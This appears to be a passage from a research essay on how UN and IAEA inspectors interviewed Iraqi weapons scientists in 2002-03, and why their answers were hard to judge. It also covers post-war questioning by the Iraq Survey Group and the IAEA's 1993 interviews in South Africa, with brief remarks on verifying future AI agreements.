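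The plan to interview scientists abroad was repeatedly delayed. TIME's sources close to the inspections expected UNMOVIC to begin inviting scientists to Cyprus within days, before Blix's report of 27 January. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), a short item on Military.com, relayed a Washington Post report on 10 January that Iraq had effectively ruled out such trips. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still examining the "practical modalities". On 7 March Blix told the Council that he intended to request interviews abroad shortly, but the inspectors left eleven days later. The IAEA had resolved its own arrangements for interviews abroad before then, but too late to use them.

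UNMOVIC had apparently not made a single request to interview someone abroad in the four months after the resolution passed. Iraq would probably have obstructed any departures, but without a request, UNMOVIC never tested whether it would. If UNMOVIC had asked ten people in December and Iraq had blocked all ten, the Council would have learned something about how Iraq was cooperating, and much more than if all ten had personally declined.

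It was also doubtful that such interviews would produce much. The American bill promised citizenship to people who would expose weapons, but as far as anyone now knows there were none. A scientist therefore had a better chance of winning a new life for his family with an exciting story than with a true denial. A true denial might not be believed either, since Ekéus had not believed the one Kamel gave abroad.

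### Witnesses, then tape recorders

The first formal interview was on 24 December 2002. An IAEA team inspecting Baghdad's technical university asked to speak to Sabah Abdel Nour, a professor who had worked in the old nuclear programme. The team picked a private office at random and used no cameras or recorders, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*. Choosing the room at random meant that nobody could have bugged it in advance. But Abdel Nour did not want to be interviewed alone. In Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* (2002), he describes how he apologised and asked for someone from the National Monitoring Directorate, who then sat through the meeting of more than an hour.

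The second interview, three days later, went worse. The IAEA spoke to a metallurgist, Kathem Mujbel, about the disputed aluminium tubes. Hiro Ueki, the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, then announced that Mujbel had given "technical details of a military programme", which had attracted attention as a possible prelude to a secret nuclear one. Mujbel denied this on Iraqi television, as The Irish Times' *Arms inspectors talk to key scientist* recounts. He said that he worked on restoring tubes and had nothing to do with any programme. The next day Ueki issued a clarification through the IAEA, saying that the team had known Mujbel had no part in the past nuclear programme and that he had not meant his statement as a judgement that Iraq had a secret one.

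Ueki's first statement may have been narrowly accurate, since even by Iraq's account the tubes were for a military programme. But he had used the words "clandestine nuclear programme" in a statement about a named man's interview, while the United States was threatening to invade over such a programme. After this, any Iraqi scientist could give a respectable reason for wanting a record of what he had said.

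Iraqi scientists repeatedly refused private interviews in January, and British officials were getting impatient. John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote in a brief of 16 January that the IAEA had held the only two formal interviews so far, and that both interviewees had asked for Iraqi officials to be present. He thought that interviews could uncover gaps in "Iraq's cover story", but worried that the inspectors lacked the expertise to conduct them well. He assumed that there was a cover story, which made a refusal look like part of it. The Iraq Inquiry records that Tony Blair, the prime minister, pressed Blix on 17 January to hold interviews without minders.

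Blix and ElBaradei raised the matter in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, and Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. The promise had no effect at first. Blix told the Council on 27 January that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews, and that all of them would speak only at the Directorate or with an Iraqi official present. ElBaradei had made three such requests, and all were refused.

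UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* correctly reported the following day that inspectors had asked 13 people for private interviews and had held none. The inspectors' joint statement from the same day, published by the IAEA, agreed that none had been held but gave the number of people asked as 16. On 29 January the IAEA corrected this to 16 requests made to 13 people. UNMOVIC had asked three of them twice, once before the agreement of 20 January and once after it, so all three had refused again after Iraq had promised to encourage them to accept.

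In the first private interview, on 6 February, a biologist spoke to UNMOVIC for three and a half hours at the Baghdad hotel where the inspectors lived, according to Fox News' *Blix: Interview Suggests Effort by Iraq*. Blix said the Iraqis seemed to be making an effort, but he wanted to see a lot more that weekend, when he and ElBaradei were due back in Baghdad. On 7 February, UNMOVIC interviewed a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, and the IAEA interviewed a chemical engineer, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*. No Iraqi witness attended any of these interviews.

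Then UNMOVIC's interviews stopped again. On 12 February a senior biological scientist kept his appointment but declined "the UNMOVIC format", according to *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists*. The next evening another senior scientist came without a witness but also declined the format. The dispute was now over tape recording. According to Reuters, Ueki said on 18 February that everyone UNMOVIC had approached since the first three interviews had insisted on a recording, which UNMOVIC considered unacceptable. The IAEA had held five interviews by then and allowed people to tape them.

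More people accepted UNMOVIC's terms for private interviews from the end of February. Blix reported to the Council on 7 March that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and 10 had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the past week. He said that Iraq now seemed to have encouraged people not to ask for minders or tapes. Some still did, and on 11 March UNMOVIC called off an interview with a chemical researcher who insisted on a tape recorder. According to the IAEA's statement that day, this was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail over a condition set by the interviewee, while nine had gone ahead.

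| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had sought | Held | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 people | 0 | United Nations |
| 28 January | 13 people, 16 requests | 0 | IAEA |
| 28 February | 28 people | 3 | UNMOVIC, Reuters |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 | Blix |
| 18 March | 54 interviews | 14 | Arms Control Today |

These figures are roughly consistent. Three interviews in early February and nine between 28 February and 11 March make 12, which leaves two of the 14 for the last week. The final total of 54 is for interviews requested, so it may count some people more than once, as the figure of 16 did in January. Either way, UNMOVIC got about a quarter of the private interviews it requested.

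### Who was refusing?

Iraq said that it had encouraged the scientists and that they were making their own decisions. President Bush accused Saddam Hussein of threatening to kill scientists who agreed to private interviews, Fox News reported.

Scientists' acceptances of private interviews followed the diplomatic calendar closely, which suggests that the government had a lot of influence over their decisions. UNMOVIC's first three private interviews took place on the two days before Blix and ElBaradei arrived for talks. According to the quarterly report, Iraq itself told UNMOVIC immediately before those talks that three people who had previously declined had changed their minds. UNMOVIC then held no private interviews for about three weeks, and seven in the week before Blix's next briefing to the Council. Blix assumed that Iraq had become more active because it felt that time was running out.

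Some refusals may not have been ordered. The chemical researcher on 11 March insisted on taping his interview when his government needed to look cooperative, so he may well have been afraid for himself. He could have felt this way even if nobody had threatened him that week, because he knew what sort of government he lived under and couldn't tell whether it would still be in power a month later.

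The same evidence makes it harder to interpret the cases where scientists agreed to be interviewed. If the government could produce willing interviewees when it needed them, it may have picked people it trusted or people who had nothing to reveal. Their answers could still have been true, but most of the evidence on that came after the invasion.

### What a recording does

A tape protects the interviewee against misquotation, and Mujbel would have benefited from one. An Iraqi official seems to have sat in on his interview, but that left only Iraq's account against the UN's, and few people outside Iraq would have believed Iraq's. A recording would have settled what he said, though a spokesman could still have described it badly.

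A tape also lets the government check the answers. If the interviewee goes home with a cassette, the security services can ask to hear it, and he knows this while he is talking. According to Reuters' summary, the inspectors thought that scientists might have important information but that minders and tape recorders inhibited them. A recorder is in some ways worse than a minder, because a minder may be bored, know nothing about fermentation or miss a hint, while specialists can replay a tape as often as they like. A similar problem arises when company lawyers sit in on interviews with employees.

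But an untaped interview was also dangerous for a scientist with nothing to tell. If inspectors visited a sensitive site a week after interviewing him alone, his government might suspect him, and he could not prove that he had kept quiet. Blix suggested to the Council that people might want a witness as evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would object to. Innocent and guilty scientists both had good reasons to ask for a tape, so the request was weak evidence of what they knew.

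One possible compromise would have been a recording that only the inspectors kept. They could have used it to settle a dispute like Mujbel's without giving the government a copy. A scientist's response to the offer would also have been informative, because someone who feared only misquotation should have been willing to accept, while someone who had to show the tape to an official would not. But the recording would not have helped the innocent man who needed to prove to officials that he had revealed nothing, and he would have had to trust the inspectors to keep it safe in Baghdad, where Iraqi officials had bugged their hotels in the 1990s. Untaped interviews could be bugged too, and Blix conceded on 7 March that it was difficult to rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq.

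The IAEA took the more relaxed approach and interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it chose. According to its own account, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, interviewees at first refused to appear without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if they could tape the conversation. Only two eventually spoke without an observer or a recording. UN press statements called several of these interviews private, but by UNMOVIC's standard most of them were not. The agency nevertheless found that most of the 17 had significantly helped it understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities at the time. It also questioned many scientists, managers and technicians at their workplaces during surprise inspections, when they had less time to prepare.

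The IAEA was judging its own work, and its job was easier than UNMOVIC's because far fewer issues were left unresolved from the 1990s. It often asked questions that Iraq was happy to have answered, such as what a tube was for or where a centrifuge engineer now worked. An engineer can answer these truthfully while being recorded if the truth suits his government, and inspectors can check his answers against contracts and by visiting factories. UNMOVIC wanted to know whether anyone would contradict the official account of what had happened to the anthrax and the VX. For that, people had to be able to speak without their government finding out, and UNMOVIC could not promise this to anyone in Baghdad.

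## Were the scientists interviewed in 2002 and 2003 telling the truth?

The scientists who denied that Iraq had banned weapons were right, as far as anyone can tell. The Iraq Survey Group could not rule out that some weapons had survived, but thought any that had were too few to matter militarily. Few people outside Iraq believed the denials about chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA accepted several other answers that turned out to be true, because it could check them against documents and hardware. But Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme, had hidden parts and documents in his garden since 1991 and told inspectors nothing about them.

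### Tubes, magnets and uranium

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported to the Security Council on three suspicions, about the aluminium tubes, high-strength magnets and a reported purchase of uranium from Niger. His statement, published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, is detailed enough to show what interviews contributed to each inquiry.

Albright (2003), a physicist who followed Iraq's nuclear work, reports that Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 of the tubes and that President Bush and senior officials widely described them as key centrifuge parts. Sceptics doubted Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets, partly because the tolerances (the permitted errors in a tube's dimensions) seemed too tight for a cheap rocket.

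The IAEA pieced together a coherent history of the rocket project from interviews, design documents, purchase records, samples and the minutes of committee meetings. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had measured a small number of imported rockets and based the tolerances on those measurements. Their first copies had little success. The project then languished for long periods, and each committee that looked into it changed the specifications. An invented history would probably have been simpler. Minutes can show that a committee changed a figure, an engineer who was there can explain why, and inspectors can then check his explanation against the other documents.

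The agency also consulted specialists in centrifuge manufacture, whose assessment did not depend on the interviewees' honesty. They thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use these tubes in centrifuges. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but kept the question open.

The magnets mattered because some centrifuges use them in their bearings. Iraq had declared magnets of twelve designs. Inspectors traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. They also studied drawings and analysed samples, and found that none of the declared magnets would work directly in a centrifuge bearing. Interviews were more useful for finding out about Iraq's plans. In June 2001 Iraq had signed a contract for a magnet production line, due for delivery in 2003, and Iraqi staff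 indicated that the contract would not go ahead. Documents supported them, but intentions are hard to verify, so the IAEA also asked whether it made economic sense for Iraq to produce its own magnets. Its experts thought it did. They noted that Iraq probably had the expertise to make centrifuge magnets as well, so the agency planned to keep monitoring the equipment.

Testimony mattered least in the case of Niger. Several governments had given the IAEA documents that pointed to a sale of uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Iraq and Niger both denied the sale, as they probably would have whether or not it had happened. Iraq added that one of its officials had visited several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, which might have given rise to the reports. The IAEA then compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with letters from Niger's government, and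 concluded that they were forgeries. It added that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Iraq's denial of the sale seems to have been true, but the inspectors could have exposed the forgeries without any Iraqi testimony.

In all three inquiries, the IAEA could compare the answers with other information. ElBaradei gave this as a reason to keep interviewing people under conditions the agency did not like. The agency also interviewed three Iraqi exiles outside Iraq in the last weeks before the war.

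But inspectors could not fully check some true answers. HMX is a high explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons, and Iraq said it had moved 32 of its 228 tonnes for civilian use. IAEA inspectors followed the paperwork, visited the sites and found traces of HMX where Iraq said it had stored it, but they had no technical way to measure how much had already exploded. UNMOVIC had the same difficulty with anthrax poured into the ground, though the IAEA had much better records.

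The answers that the IAEA accepted fit what the Iraq Survey Group later concluded about nuclear weapons design from its own interviews, site visits and captured documents. But even well-checked answers persuade only people who trust the checkers, and the US government had not accepted these. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that Powell repeated the claim about the tubes to the Security Council on 7 March after ElBaradei had rejected it.

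### True denials that few people believed

Amir al-Saadi, Iraq's negotiator with the inspectors, maintained that the country had no banned weapons. He told German television the same thing when he gave himself up to American forces in April 2003, after the government he might have been protecting had fallen.

There were good reasons to doubt his word. He had been deputy to Hussein Kamel at the organisation responsible for the weapons, and he had represented a government that lied about its biological programme for four years. The Iraq Survey Group recorded him citing an old Arabic proverb, "You overlook many truths from a liar," which applied to him too, since this history made even his true statements easy to disbelieve.

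Al-Saadi thought Iraq had brought much of this on itself. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein ordered the unsupervised destruction of 1991 to conceal what Iraq had owned, and al-Saadi compared the harm this decision did to Iraq with the harm done by invading Kuwait.

He also described how he stopped trusting the inspectors. UNSCOM's laboratories found traces of decayed VX on fragments of missile warheads, and American tests in February 1998 confirmed the result, but later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq insisted that it had never put VX in a weapon and accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. Al-Saadi told the group that Iraqi officials then "lost faith with UNSCOM" and decided that nothing they did would get sanctions lifted. People who expect to be disbelieved have less reason to try to convince anyone, so the distrust probably made Iraq's true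 statements less convincing.

In February 2003 Iraq named 83 people who it said had helped to destroy chemical weapons in 1991. If they had told inspectors the same thing, the main point would probably have been true, but UNMOVIC reached so few of them that nobody knows how it would have judged them as a group. Thirty separate interviews might have been decent evidence if drivers, labourers and chemists had independently described the same pit, the same week and roughly the same number of shells. But the National Monitoring Directorate supplied the names, and it could have brought all thirty people together beforehand to agree on a story.

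An honest denial could also be weak evidence, because few Iraqis knew whether anyone else had weapons. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, began to wonder in the autumn of 2002 whether Saddam had hidden something. Huwaysh could not see why Bush would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information. A year earlier, Saddam had asked Huwaysh whether he was running any programmes that Saddam did not know about. Huwaysh said no and assumed the question was a test.

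The generals were no better informed. Saddam had hinted to them that he had "something in his hand", and Tariq Aziz recalled that they were surprised to hear in December 2002 that there were no such weapons. If the minister responsible for making weapons was unsure, a chemist in one laboratory could say only that he did not know of any. Inspectors had to combine many such statements, and even then they might have missed a small, separate project that none of the interviewees knew about.

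The officials who sat in on interviews could be ignorant too. The Iraq Survey Group found that Huwaysh's organisation had run a deception campaign against the National Monitoring Directorate, hiding purchases of dual-use equipment because it saw the Directorate as an obstacle. So a minder might have vouched in good faith for a false answer.

Iraq's denials were weakest on missiles. Its Al Samud II had flown 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq began to destroy these missiles on 1 March 2003. After the war, engineers described designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. Duelfer, in *Finding the Truth*, also wrote that his teams had found some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared to the UN. The scientists' government was telling the truth about the stocks while breaking other rules, and an inspector who caught it breaking them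 would have had reason to doubt its other statements.

Foreign experts had their own reasons for confidence. David Kay, a former inspector who led the Iraq Survey Group's search until December 2003, included himself when he told US senators in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong" (quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*).

### What Obeidi kept in his garden

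Some days after American troops took Baghdad, Obeidi approached US journalists and said that he knew about Iraq's nuclear programme, according to NTI's *The Man with Iraq’s Bomb in his Garden*. He then gave American officials the material he had hidden, which included some of the hardest centrifuge parts to make and a two-foot stack of documents with detailed centrifuge designs. KSL reported that a centrifuge assembled from the parts would not have made much uranium. The material was valuable because it preserved knowledge. In a statement of 26 June, the CIA (2003) relayed Obeidi's description of it as a complete template for rebuilding a centrifuge programme.

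The IAEA had interviewed Obeidi without learning any of this, but it is not clear when or how. The CIA said that inspectors had last interviewed him in 2002. Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find* reported that the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said it was that autumn, while KSL's official said they had interviewed him often that year. The inspectors did not return to Iraq until late November 2002, and their first formal interview was with someone else. If the American officials were right, he probably spoke to inspectors informally during their first few weeks back, perhaps at his workplace.

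The evidence does not establish that Obeidi was one of the people the IAEA interviewed privately in February 2003. The IAEA did speak to centrifuge specialists, but its reports to the Council do not name the people it interviewed, and the CIA's date counts against a private interview with him that month. His case therefore can't show that a scientist kept a secret from inspectors even when no official or tape recorder was in the room.

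Sources also disagree about who told Obeidi to hide the material. A CIA review of his memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*, says the order came in 1991 from his boss, Saddam's son-in-law, which means Kamel. A US government editorial on Voice of America says it came from Saddam's son Qusay. Kamel is more plausible, because he ran the weapons programmes, and the presidential secretary recalled him saying in 1991 that he would order biological scientists to hide evidence in their homes. But the two men worked together on concealment, so both versions could be partly true.

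If Qusay was behind the order, telling inspectors about the barrel meant betraying a man who still helped to run the security services. If it was Kamel, he had fled and died, but the government had since told scientists to hand over any weapons papers in their houses, with execution as a possible punishment. Obeidi would have had to confess that he had kept his. Either way, he had a good reason to say nothing, even if he did not want Iraq to build a bomb.

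Kay told CNN that inspectors could not have found the barrel without the scientist's help, The Washington Times (2003) reported: "I couldn't have done it. My successors couldn't have done it." Searches of homes sometimes worked. In January 2003 inspectors found about 2,000 pages at another scientist's house, and the IAEA had analysed them by mid-February, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. The pages concerned the old laser enrichment programme and did not change the agency's conclusions. But papers in a house are easier to find than a barrel under a rose bed, and inspectors could not realistically have dug up the garden of every former nuclear scientist.

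Fleischer said the discovery supported the administration's view that Iraq had lied. It did show that someone in authority had broken the ceasefire terms in 1991 and that the violation had lasted twelve years. But the parts came from the old programme, and nothing about them suggested a new one. By staying silent, Obeidi withheld important information about how quickly Iraq might restart enrichment, but he did not lead the IAEA to a wrong conclusion about whether Iraq had restarted it.

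Obeidi also told the Americans that he had hidden the material as part of a secret, high-level plan to revive the nuclear programme after sanctions. Jafar, who had run the programme's calutron work, told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq's only preparation for a revival was to keep its scientists in the country. Jafar may not have known about the material in the garden, or he may have been minimising his own role. The Americans wanted Obeidi as a source, and he later moved to the United States with his family, so he had some reason to make the barrel sound important.

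People who had left Iraq could also be unreliable. The same CIA review discusses Khidir Hamza, an earlier defector (not the Hamza who complained of "mafia behaviour"), who claimed in a book that he had played a leading role in designing Iraq's bomb. A former colleague, Imad Khadduri, later published a long list of what he said were Hamza's embellishments, which he said the West had noticed too late.

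### What had the scientists been told?

On 5 February 2003, Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was terrorising its scientists. He said that Saddam had warned them in December of serious consequences for themselves and their families if they revealed anything sensitive. He claimed they had signed documents acknowledging that they could be put to death for divulging information. He said that anyone who agreed to an interview abroad would be treated as a spy. He also said that officials had issued a false death certificate for one scientist, who was then sent into hiding, and that a dozen experts were under house arrest in one of Saddam's guest houses.

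The evidence supports the general charge fairly well. A former official of the National Monitoring Directorate told the Iraq Survey Group that interviews with scientists had been one of the regime's main worries before UNMOVIC arrived. When asked why, if there was nothing to hide, he said the regime saw any such meeting with foreigners as a security threat. The group also found that Vice President Ramadan, who headed the committee dealing with inspections, had gradually relaxed the government's opposition to private interviews. The January refusals were therefore at least partly government policy, whatever the scientists wanted.

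Scientists did sign papers that threatened them with death, but the ones the group describes had almost the opposite purpose from those Powell spoke of. A former employee of the military industries signed one in 1993, another about a year later and a third in 1999. In the first, he acknowledged that he was under orders to comply with UN restrictions and that the penalty for disobeying was death. The group describes the second as similar. After Kamel fled in 1995, about 500 nuclear scientists and officials met and signed statements that they would not hide equipment or documents. In 1997 Huwaysh made his staff certify, again on pain of death, that they had no weapons documents, and they handed over rooms full of documents.

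More such orders followed in the last weeks before the war. On 20 January 2003 the military industries told their company directors to give up any banned weapons or face severe penalties. Five days later the head of the National Monitoring Directorate told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had none. In December, Saddam himself had ordered senior officials to cooperate completely, and said the Guard should show inspectors even its battle plans if they asked.

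The group did not think Iraq was acting purely in good faith. It noted that the forms gave Iraq something to show the UN, and that they may have kept any research under tight control by stopping scientists from working on weapons on their own initiative. Still, the forms were instructions to obey the UN's rules. Someone who heard only that scientists were signing papers about weapons on pain of death could easily have reached Powell's conclusion. Iraq may also have used both kinds of document, or given the warning orally, as Saddam did with many sensitive orders.

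Powell's more colourful claims have less support. The group's long account of the regime's dealings with inspectors does not mention a false death certificate or a dozen experts locked in a guest house. This omission is only weak evidence against the claims, but they are not safe to rely on.

### Why honest and dishonest answers looked the same

A scientist with no banned weapons to reveal could still know many things his government wanted to keep secret. Huwaysh told his managers to hide purchases of conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia. Security officers hid anything about political prisoners or about Saddam's family and movements, because Saddam was convinced inspectors could help American bombers find him. Officials also refused to discuss how Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, for fear that Iran would claim compensation. A chemist who had filled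 shells in 1985 might have sweated when an inspector asked about shells, whether or not Iraq still had chemical weapons in 2003.

A refusal or a nervous denial was evidence of a hidden programme only to the extent that scientists who knew of one behaved this way more often than scientists who didn't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95 per cent of scientists who knew of a hidden programme would refuse to be interviewed alone, and so would 90 per cent of those who knew of none. An inspector who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a programme should then raise his estimate to only about 51 per cent after a refusal. He would also learn little from a flat denial, because both groups would give one. Fear made the two groups behave more alike, so the more frightened the scientists were, the less inspectors could learn from their behaviour.

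Some scientists may have feared eavesdropping that was not happening. ElBaradei told the Council in March that the IAEA was looking for ways to relieve people's worry that other Iraqis were listening in on the interviews. After the war, a former officer of Iraq's signals intelligence branch said that his service had bugged inspectors' hotel rooms in the 1990s but not in 2002 and 2003. This is one man's account, and he could not speak for every security agency. Even if he was right, a scientist in a Baghdad hotel that winter had no way to know that the room was not bugged, and acted as if it might be.

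### Questioning the same people after the invasion

After Saddam's government fell, the Iraq Survey Group could detain the people inspectors had wanted to interview and question them for months. It interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. Duelfer considered these interviews the best way to learn what the regime had intended and what had become of its programmes. Several of the detained weapons managers were technicians with no great love for Saddam, and over time they supplied much of what the group learned.

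They could now explain episodes that had puzzled inspectors for years, such as the half a million pages found in 1995 in a chicken house that supposedly belonged to Kamel. The group learned that a colonel in the Special Republican Guard had kept the papers in a Baghdad house, then moved them when Kamel fled. His men burned about a quarter of them over nearly two days. Then someone thought of blaming Kamel, so they drove the remaining boxes to his farm by night. The inspectors had noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them, but could not work out what had happened.

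The group questioned detainees patiently. According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the group's report, analysts gave senior detainees written "homework", and some replied at length. After interrogators confronted Ramadan with a captured document that showed his part in allocating oil contracts, he described how the regime had corrupted the UN's oil-for-food programme. A single FBI agent questioned Saddam for several hours a day over several months. The agent learned enough about the weapons programmes to notice when a casual remark mattered.

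Expertise made a large difference. A British former UN inspector led the group's missile team and could quickly tell when an engineer was hiding the truth. Many of the professional interrogators knew little about weapons, because military practice separated them from the specialists. Some analysts also kept testing the pre-war intelligence assessments when they should have been asking what had actually existed.

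Detainees had a different reason to lie once they were in custody, because they expected prosecution. Many tried to avoid sensitive subjects by repeating what the interrogators already knew or by blaming people who had died or left the country and could not contradict them. Ali Hasan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for his part in gas attacks on the Kurds, talked colourfully and at length but never admitted anything incriminating. General Sabir al-Duri, by contrast, openly connected himself with assassinations and torture. Both men were in the same kind of custody, so custody alone cannot explain how much a detainee told.

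Detainees' habit of blaming absent people is a problem for the group's account of the early 1990s, which centers on Kamel and Qusay, both dead by the time the group reported. The two men probably did direct the concealment, since they held the relevant posts, but witnesses had every reason to exaggerate the men's role. Several officials also said that Huwaysh had ordered long-range missile designs, but Huwaysh, who was alive and in custody, denied it.

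The detainees were more convincing about the absence of weapons than about Saddam's plans. Their denials fitted the army's behaviour. A former officer pointed out that nobody had moved artillery to special handling points before the invasion or arranged to receive convoys of chemical shells. In one Republican Guard corps, the chemical defence battalions had left their equipment in barracks. There was much less physical evidence that Saddam intended to revive the programmes, and the detainees, who had survived by guessing what he wanted, were inferring his plans. Aziz was sure that Saddam would have restarted the programmes, but said that Saddam had never formally stated this. Aziz thought Iraq could have had weapons within two years of the end of sanctions, while Huwaysh guessed five years for many of the programmes.

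After the war, Iraqis could also profit from falsely claiming that there were weapons, though before the invasion they could get into serious trouble for reporting a hidden one. The group followed up reports of hidden caches, which almost never led anywhere and were often attempts to get reward money. Some of the most interesting documents about weapons turned out to be forgeries.

Many weapons scientists were not in custody, and at first most were willing to help. Then American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial, and the scientists began to avoid the group. The insurgency made them more reluctant, because insurgents might take revenge on anyone who helped the Americans. By October 2003, Kay was reporting that many of the Iraqis his team spoke to had been threatened (*Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, transcript by American Rhetoric). The Americans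 could not protect every scientist, but before the questioning started they could have decided which past work would not lead to prosecution and told the scientists.

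## How have interviews of weapons scientists gone in other countries?

Interviews went much better in South Africa than in Iraq, because the South African government wanted outsiders to believe that it had given up its nuclear weapons. In Iran, the IAEA never got to question the man who had led the country's weapons work. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after a US-led coalition defeated it in war, and an AI agreement would probably not start that way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers agreements that states would join voluntarily. South Africa is the best example of interviews by consent working, although its officials had kept the bombs secret through earlier cooperative meetings.

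### South Africa before it admitted to the bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It took them apart around July 1991, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise never to make nuclear weapons. That October it declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the material such bombs need. The Belfer Center notes that the declaration did not mention the weapons programme. This was legal, because South Africa did not have to say where the uranium had come from or what it had been for.

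Between December 1991 and August 1992, an IAEA team met South African atomic energy officials five times and asked for the plants' old operating records. The team then reported finding no evidence that the country's list of nuclear facilities was incomplete. South Africa kept its bombs secret for another six months. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, outside observers had meanwhile guessed correctly from the amount of uranium that there had been a weapons programme. A government can therefore answer the questions inspectors are entitled to ask and still hide what they most want to know.

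### Questioning the South African staff in 1993

President F. W. de Klerk announced South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to visit. Apartheid was about to end, and before losing power his government wanted an independent record of what it had done. Teams of about a dozen people made three main visits between April and August. Most of the inspectors had worked on the inspections in Iraq and expected to be lied to. The South Africans had watched the IAEA destroy buildings in Iraq and feared similar treatment. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, recalls that both sides relaxed within a day or two. He was an American weapons engineer on the team, so he is describing his own work.

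The inspectors asked about the history of South Africa's weapons programme, the design of the bombs, how the country had dismantled them and what it had planned to build next. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the inspectors wrote their history of the programme from official documents, programme records and interviews with the main staff. That history runs from research on explosives for mining in 1971, through the prime minister's approval of a weapons programme in 1974, to the order to dismantle everything in February 1990.

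Even cooperative witnesses may describe events in a flattering way. The IAEA reported that South Africa completed a deliverable prototype in 1982 but no qualified production model until 1987, and attributed most of the delay to rigorous safety and security work. Kelley gives a compatible but less flattering account, in which a dummy military test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect that stopped production while engineers redesigned the mechanism.

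The IAEA also had trouble finding people who were allowed to hear the answers. Its staff are not supposed to learn bomb design, and only Kelley had a weapons clearance from his own country. He therefore conducted every interview that revealed design details, then gave the agency's head a summary that left those details out. Some colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons pressed the South Africans for design information anyway. A Russian contractor helped with part of the assessment, but the agency largely had to rely on Kelley's judgment of the designs. Inspectors of AI companies might have a similar problem, because an inspector who learns enough to tell what a training run was for may also learn how to copy it.

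South Africa ruled out two subjects in advance. The IAEA could not ask who abroad had supplied the programme, because the answers might lead to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. It also could not ask about the military systems meant to deliver the bombs, because South Africa had only recently stopped fighting in Angola. Kelley considered these limits reasonable and says people occasionally ignored them in private conversation.

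The first limit removed much of the legal risk of answering questions, which the Americans later failed to do for Iraqi scientists. But it probably had a drawback, because foreign suppliers can help other countries too. Kelley reports that in 1993 one of the former weapons plants was making magnets of a size and strength used in centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

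### Which records were missing

On 17 March 1993, De Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before his announcement. Staff had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because they thought of it as ordinary metal. There were no records of how staff had dismantled the demonstration device or the early experimental devices. For the deliverable bombs, inspectors had brief handwritten lists, which they compared with surviving logbooks and the identification numbers on leftover parts.

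South Africa's enrichment plant still had 15 years of operating records. In PNNL's conversations with former inspectors, one recalls that the South Africans had kept these against the rules, and that without them nobody could have checked whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA had the FBI and agencies in other countries test the age of the papers, and their results agreed.

These records also made the officials' explanations much more useful, because inspectors would have had little reason to accept them without the logbooks. The IAEA's first calculation for the plant had shown an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The team went over particular periods of operation and shutdown with the officials until the discrepancy was small enough to put down to normal uncertainty in old data.

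Like Iraq in 1991, South Africa had destroyed its weapons in secret, along with most of the paperwork. But inspectors could weigh its enriched uranium, which they could not do with Iraq's anthrax. The IAEA also gave South Africa some benefit of the doubt. It saw no indication that substantial amounts of natural or depleted uranium were missing, though nobody had kept the records that would have shown whether they were.

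The main facts were clear within six months, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. By then it had lost most of its files on the 1993 visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them. Much of what anyone now knows about the day-to-day questioning comes from Kelley's memory.

The IAEA's success in South Africa was also limited to the nuclear programme. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that no international body verified the dismantlement of the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

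### What the treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, gives inspectors the "right to interview any facility personnel", but only with officials of the inspected state in the room. This rule is in its Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. In Iraq, resolution 1441 let inspectors exclude such minders.

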